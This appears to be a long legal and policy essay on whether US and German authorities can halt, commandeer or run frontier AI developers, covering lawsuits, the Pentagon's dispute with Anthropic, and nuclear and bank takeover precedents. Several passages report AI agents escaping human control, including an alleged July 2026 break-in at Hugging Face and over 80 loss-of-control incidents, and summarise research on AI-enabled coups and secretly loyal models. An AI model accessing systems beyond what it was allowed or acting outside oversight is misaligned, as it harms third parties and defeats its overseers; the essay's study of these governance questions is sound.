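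The agency would then need reasons that apply to every developer it ordered to stop. If it cited only the attack on Hugging Face, Google and Meta could repeat Feldman's objection and ask why they had to stop because of OpenAI's agents. Evidence from every developer would help. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several frontier companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which their models acted without human control. OpenAI's spokesman has also said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. He was defending OpenAI against a lawsuit that singled it out, but an agency could quote him to justify an industry-wide halt.

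The agency would find it harder to justify stopping training. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a judge could reasonably ask whether secure test environments would have been enough. The agency could answer that stronger models would be harder to contain in any environment, but it would need evidence of this in its records before it issued the order. Salazar's second order met this requirement better than his first, although Feldman doubted that the new documents showed any real deliberation.

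Procedure could also cause long delays. An order to a whole industry may count as a rule, which an agency normally has to publish in draft for public comment. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days or more in public comment and 90 days in a second review. Together these steps take about eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule.

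Agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", but courts interpret this exception narrowly. A federal appeals court accepted it for a 2003 rule that kept people who posed security risks from holding pilot's licences. A district court rejected it for the Covid-era mask requirement on public transport. A sudden pause on training might qualify after an attack, but would be less likely to qualify if officials had known about the danger for a year. Congress could avoid the argument by exempting emergency halts from the usual steps.

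Due process is probably a smaller obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to use fair procedures before it deprives anyone of property, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. Courts give little protection to a company's general freedom to do business. Mark and Scher think due process poses a negligible risk to a licensing system, but advise lawmakers to define what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins. A company halfway through an expensive training run would have a better claim to a prompt hearing than a company that had only planned one.

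### Whether training a model is speech

Developers could also argue that a pause violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The courts that heard his case treated source code as protected expression because people use it to share ideas, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine.

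Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn another person's opinion. On this view, an agency would take less legal risk by limiting large training runs than by forbidding researchers to publish a new training method, a ban that MIRI's proposed international agreement might require.

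If a court treated model development as speech, banning it in advance could be a prior restraint, which judges presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. Under the standard that emerged, the government can block publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The government has rarely met such a standard. In 1979 it persuaded a district judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

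Licensing is easier to justify than a complete moratorium. Courts accept it, even for speech, if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows judicial review and makes the government prove its case for refusing. Mark and Scher therefore consider approval rules much safer legally. The difference could be small in practice, because an approval system whose standards no company can yet meet would also stop development.

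A moratorium may face less legal risk if it doesn't depend on what a model might say. A limit on the number of operations in a training run, for example, would apply equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins. Courts apply a less demanding test to rules that don't depend on the content of speech, and they have often upheld limits on software based on what it does, such as restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns.

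Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer can now cite the July 2026 attack, but the victim detected and stopped that break-in, so it is not irreparable harm. The argument about speech also reached court in April 2026, when the developer xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing partly that developing an AI model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The Colorado law requires developers to take reasonable care but does not stop them from training models, so a pause would face a stronger version of the same objection.

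### Asking a judge to freeze the frontier

A court can also impose a halt itself. US state AI laws give nobody the power to interrupt a running system, as Perez notes, so people who want a halt have turned to older laws.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that building systems the companies cannot control violates the state's policies on safe AI development, public nuisances and unauthorised access to computers. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, such as air pollution from a factory.

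*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

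Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The companies will probably dispute this and argue that a decision to freeze an industry belongs to the legislature. No court had ruled when California filed its own suit four days later.

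A judge who wanted to grant the freeze would have trouble wording it. Southwick's opinion does not bind California's courts, but they too can punish contempt only if the order was clear, and "more capable" is not clear. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or a company might give an old model better tools without retraining it. The judge could name specific tests or a limit on compute, though companies might find ways around those too. The freeze would also preserve the current ranking of the five companies, and it would not bind a developer outside the case, such as a Chinese laboratory.

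The First Amendment might be a bigger problem for a court-ordered halt than for one imposed by a regulator. An injunction is a standard example of a prior restraint, and a court order would lack the application process that makes licensing easier to defend. But the plaintiffs would not need a new statute from Congress, and the judge would hear evidence from both sides before imposing a lasting halt, which gives the companies more protection than Anthropic had in June.

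### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other people's systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office,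 according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta's demands are narrower than the nonprofits'. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI could continue training if it met those terms. The order would be easier to defend than a freeze because it addresses what went wrong in July.

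The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

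Other states have asked for stricter limits. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued to block self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Since nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, a court order on those terms could last indefinitely.

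California's Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge appoint a receiver to take control of a defendant's property or business under the court's supervision. Neither the nonprofits nor Bonta has specifically asked for one, and a judge would probably consider it only if OpenAI or another company defied milder orders. This power does not contradict the 2022 claim, because a court is not a regulator, but a state official who sues an AI company could ask a judge to put someone else in charge of it.

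## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. This is the closest an American official is known to have come to commandeering a frontier AI model. He never carried out the threat. Instead, three days later, he and President Trump cut the company off from government work, and the lawsuits over that decision are still going on.

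### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

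In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

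At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said his other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

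Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour after the post, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers have since conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity.

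The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo explaining the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

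The military kept using Claude in the meantime, including to support American operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The Pentagon was already running Claude

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. A model on the Pentagon's systems stays unchanged until the department approves a replacement, and Anthropic cannot access it or see what anyone asks it. By the summer, government lawyers had turned to the concern that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

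These facts bear on Tamgen's premise about ability. The US military was already operating a frontier model, with help from contractors and cloud companies, and the developer had no switch to turn it off. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to detect it and could have sued only if somebody told it. The Pentagon therefore didn't need to seize Claude to run it. It wanted permission to use the model as it liked and some assurance that later versions would not refuse its requests.

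### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
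| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both social-media orders | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of skipping required procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |

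The April ruling shows that a company may have little protection in wartime. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation stayed in force for the five and a half months the judges took to decide the case.

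Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the courts' opposite results mainly to the wording of the two statutes, one of which refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, didn't need to find that Anthropic was an enemy. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. He wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

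The wording of the statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin has the better evidence on motive, because Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his own memo as one reason the risk had grown. But Katsas has a good point about the product, because a commander whose software will not carry out an order has a problem even if the people who trained it meant well.

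His reasoning could apply to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" and conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other such models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, writing that the 2018 act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

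On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

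Both cases concern the government's refusal to buy from Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether Hegseth could have forced the company to sell.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders that promote national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Trump and Biden administrations used the power to prioritise orders during the Covid pandemic to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from LawAI. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only until September 2025, so any later order depends on an extension.

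Whether the priority power would have worked against Anthropic would have depended on what Hegseth ordered. His strongest case would have been for an order requesting the same Claude models without the contractual restrictions, because Anthropic already supplied those models. But the regulations allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the exception is meant for terms like price and payment, and that a company could otherwise escape any order by writing a restriction into its standard contract. No court has settled whether the exception covers usage policies.

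An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Removing a contract clause does not change what a model has learned to refuse, so the Pentagon might have needed a retrained version for some tasks. A company can reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude trained to choose targets by itself is arguably a different product from any that Anthropic sells. If the First Amendment protects designing a model's training, as some developers argue, forcing engineers to do that work might also be compelled speech.

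The outcome of an order for the weights is harder to predict. Copies of Claude were already running on systems the Pentagon controlled, so an order for another copy to use in the same way would have resembled ordinary business, but an order for weights that the department's own engineers could retrain would have gone much further. The 1950 act originally had a separate title that let the president requisition property for defence. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, which makes it difficult to argue that the remaining power to place orders includes a power to confiscate.

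The act could also be used to slow AI development. LawAI's memo suggests that a president could try to allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet licensing conditions, though it calls this use unprecedentedly aggressive. Another section protects companies from antitrust suits if they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the president. The memo suggests that such an agreement could set a pace for larger training runs or pause them. The antitrust protection could remove one obstacle to Amodei's plan for rival companies to limit their own progress.

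### Taking over facilities and companies

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to giving the government control over operation. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may close any facility for wire communication or have a government department use or control it, as long as the owner receives just compensation. The president has a similar power over radio stations in a broader range of emergencies, and Franklin Roosevelt used it after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

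No president is known to have used section 706 against an internet service or a data centre, so no court has decided whether it covers them. The act defines wire communication as sending writing, pictures or sounds by wire, and includes the related equipment and services. An official could argue that this describes a chatbot, which sends text to users over cables. The developer would answer that its servers mainly compute, and that sending the result is the smallest part of the job. The official's argument would be even weaker against a cluster of chips that only trains models, or against a model that nobody outside the company uses. Even if a court allowed the government to control the building, it might not allow officials to copy the weights stored there. LawAI's memo lists the radio power among its less promising options.

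A president with no suitable statute would have to overcome the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because a strike was about to stop production. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure on 2 June by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

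Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when the president acts against its will. Congress has said almost nothing about seizing AI companies, so a president's power to do so today would probably be uncertain. The bills now before Congress could change this. If Congress gave officials the power to halt dangerous models but not to take them, a court could conclude that it had deliberately chosen the milder remedy, as it had in 1947, which might make it harder for a president to seize them.

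One weakness of *Youngstown* as protection for an AI company is that it doesn't apply if a statute authorises the seizure. The Court mentioned two statutes that allowed presidents to take property under conditions Truman had not met. One, part of the Defense Production Act, has lapsed, but the other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order supplies that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over and operate the plant of a company that refuses to fill the order. The section fits Anthropic badly because Congress was thinking of factories and Claude is also a commercial product. It might fit a model built only for the military much better.

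The other weakness is that a court ruling may come too late. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after he seized the steel mills, and the companies then got them back. In that time, officials could copy a model's weights many times, and a court order to return the copies would be hard to enforce.

Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to challenge Trump's order to stop using its products, but this was the only claim Lin rejected outright. She found that the company's passing references to procurement law did not show that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. *Youngstown* is much more useful to a company that the government wants to take over than to one it has stopped buying from.

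### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the country fights. Amodei agreed at least in part, writing that the department makes military decisions and private companies do not. Michael raised a practical objection, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement for a weapon that may have seconds to respond. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, made a similar argument after Lin's ruling. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) said Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful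 military uses.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not show that a company must sell to the military on any terms. Hegseth's case for compulsion would be much stronger if only one company could provide something the country needed to defend itself, but he himself said he had many other suppliers.

The principle also leaves open which elected officials should decide. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit because the department's own lawyers would usually judge what is lawful, often in secret. Congress could settle the argument by passing a law on autonomous weapons and on AI surveillance of Americans, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

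Some people go further and want the state to build the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A government project might protect its model weights from foreign spies better than a company can. Supporters can also argue that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

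That last argument assumes that voters keep this power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how they might lose it. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper's main concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having better AI than everyone else.

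Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, cover uses of AI that could let a government act against its people with less human cooperation. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an autonomous weapon follows its operator's commands unless it has been trained not to. A government that wants to watch all its critics needs far fewer analysts if a model can read everything they write. In an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on such uses even in democracies.

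A company may not be a safe custodian either. Amodei is unelected, and Davidson and his colleagues think the head of an AI company could use its models to take power. They want developers and governments to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, check it for hidden loyalties and share access to it among several institutions.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder to get the Pentagon to accept the first of these safeguards. A model trained to refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse an order that the department considers legal. Under Katsas's reading of the 2018 act, the department could treat such refusals as a supply-chain risk, so a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to train its models to obey.

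Another proposed safeguard is to require the legislature's consent before the government puts advanced AI to major new uses, such as autonomous weapons or domestic policing. This would involve people whom the president can't dismiss, and would force the government to describe what it plans to do. It might work badly if the president's party controlled Congress, or if Congress gave its consent too broadly. In 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and presidents kept using that authority for two decades, against groups that did not exist in 2001. Consent that covered a specific use and expired after a year or two would be harder to apply to uses Congress hadn't approved.

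### How much it matters that the Pentagon is not a regulator

Hegseth runs a defence ministry, not a regulator, so strictly speaking the dispute does not refute Tamgen's 2022 claim about regulators. He threatened Anthropic with powers that belong to the president, and punished it mostly by using the Pentagon's position as a customer.

The distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because regulators and defence ministries often answer to the same president. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as independent regulators, but both acted within days of Trump's social-media post. On 28 February, the day after the post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff soon afterwards to remove Claude from its systems. These agencies only stopped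 using a product, but presidents have also chosen civilian departments to run what they seized, as with the coal mines in 1943. Truman chose the Commerce Department to run the steel mills. The same department sent Anthropic the June export order and would enforce several of the bills now before Congress.

Whether a regulator holds a model's weights therefore matters more than what the regulator is called. If it can only halt development, a president who wants to run the model must still get the weights from the company, which can go to court and cite *Youngstown*. If the regulator already has a copy for testing, the president could tell it to pass the copy to the Pentagon, and the developer might not find out in time to object. Congress could prevent this by requiring regulators to test models on the developer's servers and making it a crime to transfer the weights to another agency.

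## Nuclear and bank regulators that may take over and run what they regulate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which turned down a Claude model in February 2026, may in some circumstances enter a privately owned nuclear power station and run it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, can take over failed banks and regularly does so. Tamgen's legal premise about AI sounds plausible partly because people think regulators only check other people's work, which is untrue in nuclear power and banking.

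### Three sections of the Atomic Energy Act

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, the government owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and let companies use them in reactors. This is probably why the drafters wrote of "recapturing" these substances, which the act classes as special nuclear material. Three sections of the act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, let the NRC take the material back or have a plant run without its owner's consent.

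| Section | Trigger | What the NRC may do |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | Congress declares a war or national emergency, and the NRC finds the step necessary for defence and security | Suspend licences, recapture nuclear material, and order the operation of any licensed plant |
| 186(c) | The NRC revokes a licence | Retake the material immediately; in cases of "extreme importance" to national security or public health, "enter upon and operate the facility" |
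| 188 | The NRC has revoked a licence, but "public convenience and necessity" or the government's production programme requires the plant to keep running | Have someone take possession of the plant and operate it for as long as necessary, or until a new licence takes effect |

All three sections require the government to pay just compensation. Section 108 is the hardest to trigger because the U.S. Code requires Congress, rather than the president, to declare the emergency. The NRC's rules still included this power in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*.

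Revoking a licence is easier, since the grounds include a false statement in the application and a breach of any NRC regulation. The owner can normally ask for a hearing. In an extreme case, however, section 186(c) lets the NRC enter and run the plant before the usual agency hearings and court review, so the owner might have to contest the takeover while someone else is already operating the reactor.

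The "production programme" in section 188 originally belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated reactors and made material for nuclear weapons. Congress later split these jobs between the NRC, a civilian regulator, and what became the Department of Energy, which builds the country's nuclear weapons. Under the NRC's *Commission order for operation after revocation*, if the department finds that its production programme needs a plant, the NRC can order the plant to be taken over and run for the department.

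A dispute over the Shoreham plant on Long Island also showed the limits of the NRC's powers. In 1989 the plant's owner agreed with New York State to close it, and a congressman asked whether the NRC could make a company generate electricity against its will. Carr (1989), then the NRC's chairman, replied that it could do so only under the three sections. Unless Congress had declared a war or emergency, the NRC would first have to revoke the licence. It had no power to make a company finish a half-built plant. An AI law on this model would let officials keep an existing system running but not order a developer to train a new one.

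### A power that nobody has used

Carr added that the NRC had never exercised any of the three powers, and that Congress had provided no money to pay compensation under them. The NRC is not known to have used them since. Bankruptcy alone has not led to a takeover. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2001 and 2019, and kept running its Diablo Canyon reactors both times.

The NRC considered a takeover most carefully after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. NRC staff estimated that the clean-up would cost $900 million. Insurance would cover $300 million, and the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, was running short of credit. When Pennsylvania's utility commission asked what would happen if the company failed, the NRC (1980) answered that it could revoke the licence, enter the plant and decontaminate it. But it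 had no funds for this. It expected a bankruptcy court to appoint someone to take over the company's duties under NRC supervision.

Another problem, besides money, was that the NRC had no regulations or policy statements on how to use its takeover powers, according to its staff study *Potential Impact of Licensee Default on Cleanup of TMI-2* (1980). About 1,250 people were working on the clean-up, and the number could rise to 2,500. The entire NRC had slightly more than 3,000 employees, of whom about 50 had managed a commercial or military reactor and 40 had operated a commercial one. Even keeping the damaged reactor safely shut down would take 100 to 150 people.

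The study suggested that a federal agency in this position could hire the company's own workers and contractors, or put 50 to 75 managers in charge of an outside contractor. It described direct management by the NRC as a last resort. In the end, the company's parent stayed solvent and finished the main clean-up in 1993.

The NRC therefore had a clear legal power to operate the plant, but it could hardly have used that power without new money and staff from other organizations. This supports Tamgen's decision to treat legal power and practical ability as separate matters.

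### Running Silicon Valley Bank for a fortnight

Congress gave the FDIC money and procedures as well as legal authority. Banks pay into a fund that the FDIC uses to protect depositors. When a bank fails, the agency that chartered it usually closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. As receiver, the FDIC takes charge of the bank's property, pays its creditors, and has the powers of its shareholders, directors and officers, including the power to "operate" the bank. It can also set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the failed one's business. The bridge bank normally has to close within two years, though the FDIC can extend this by up to three more.

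The FDIC used these powers in March 2023 on Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies. On Thursday 9 March, frightened customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The takeover then went as follows:

- Friday 10 March: California's banking department closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.
- Sunday 12 March: federal officials approved an exception that let the FDIC protect all deposits, including those above the usual limit of $250,000.
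- Monday 13 March: the FDIC moved the deposits and nearly all the assets to a bridge bank, which opened at normal hours. It removed the senior managers, appointed a board and named Tim Mayopoulos as chief executive, according to the FDIC (2023).
- Tuesday 14 March: the bridge bank confirmed that it would honour existing promises to lend. The FDIC told suppliers that they were legally obliged to keep fulfilling their contracts with it.
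- Sunday 26 March: the FDIC agreed to sell the business to First Citizens Bank, having received 27 offers from 18 bidders for all or parts of it, as S&P Global reported.
- Monday 27 March: the 17 branches began operating under First Citizens.

The FDIC would probably have preferred not to run Silicon Valley Bank. Faegre Drinker's *FDIC Finds Buyer for Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the FDIC typically has 90 days to arrange a sale once it decides that a bank may fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed too quickly for that, so the FDIC had to keep it open while looking for a buyer. First Citizens bought about $72 billion of its assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The 2023 Banking Crisis*, and the FDIC agreed to share some of the losses on them. The law requires other banks to cover the deposit insurance fund's losses from protecting uninsured depositors.

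Running a bank required far fewer officials than cleaning up a reactor because most of the bank's staff stayed. At Signature Bank, which regulators closed the same weekend, even the president, Eric Howell, stayed, as president and chief operating officer of the bridge bank. He later told senators that Signature had been solvent and well capitalised when regulators closed it (SIFMA's *Examining the Failures of Silicon Valley and Signature Bank*).

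Courts have little control over the FDIC once it is receiver. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12*, judges must pause lawsuits involving the bank for up to 90 days if the FDIC asks. Creditors can sue over claims it rejects, but courts have no jurisdiction over most other disputes about the bank's assets. The main protection is the FDIC's narrow mandate. When it sells assets, it must seek the best return, minimise losses and treat bidders fairly. It must pay depositors before other general creditors, and shareholders last. An official who wanted to keep a bank for political reasons would have trouble justifying that under these duties.

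### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a temporary measure since 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. By the summer of 2008 both were in danger of collapse. Until that July, according to the Congressional Research Service, no statute clearly set out what would happen if they became insolvent. That month Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave it powers much like the FDIC's. On 6 September, less than six weeks later, the FHFA placed both companies in conservatorship. A conservator runs a troubled company to restore it, whereas a receiver usually winds it up.

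The legal grounds for appointing a conservator include the likely loss of nearly all the company's capital and the consent of its board (U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*). Both companies' boards consented. The U.S. Code lets the FHFA, as conservator, "take over the assets of and operate" the companies, and Congress used the same words for the FDIC.

Officials described the conservatorships as temporary but gave no end date, and the law sets no maximum length. The conservatorships were still in force at the start of 2026, more than 17 years after they began. The Trump administration had been discussing selling shares to the public, but that would not necessarily end the FHFA's control.

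The government had reasons to keep the companies in conservatorship. The Treasury put about $190 billion into them, and a 2012 agreement with the FHFA gave it nearly all of their profits for several years. Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator is supposed to rebuild a company rather than drain it. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers, because the 2008 law lets it consider its own interests and the public's as well as the companies'. The decision also allowed the president to dismiss the FHFA's director at will. In March 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, removed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both boards.

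Aiyen would have recognised this as the custodian problem. The FHFA has run the companies lawfully and probably prevented a much worse housing crash in 2008, but the rescue became long-term control that benefits the government financially. An agency running a profitable AI model could easily have the same reason to keep control of it. A fixed expiry date, like the one for bridge banks, would require officials to ask the legislature if they wanted more time.

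### Germany's energy regulator as trustee

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, regulates gas and electricity networks. In April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was put in charge of a gas company.

Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, had announced that it was giving up its German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, which owned gas storage sites and supplied many German customers. An obscure Russian firm claimed to be the new owner and ordered the subsidiary's liquidation. On 4 April, Economy Minister Robert Habeck made the Bundesnetzagentur trustee of Gazprom Germania until the end of September. The regulator received the shareholders' voting rights and could instruct or replace the subsidiary's managers. It brought in a new head, and most of the staff kept supplying gas.

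The minister relied on a general power in Germany's foreign-trade law to restrict particular transactions and actions to prevent danger. This is a rather weak legal basis for running a company, similar to Lutnick's use of export controls against Anthropic. In May 2022 the German parliament amended the Energy Security Act to expressly allow trusteeships over critical energy companies for up to six months at a time. The government moved the trusteeship of Gazprom Germania, now called SEFE, under the new law in June, lent the company billions of euros and nationalised it in November.

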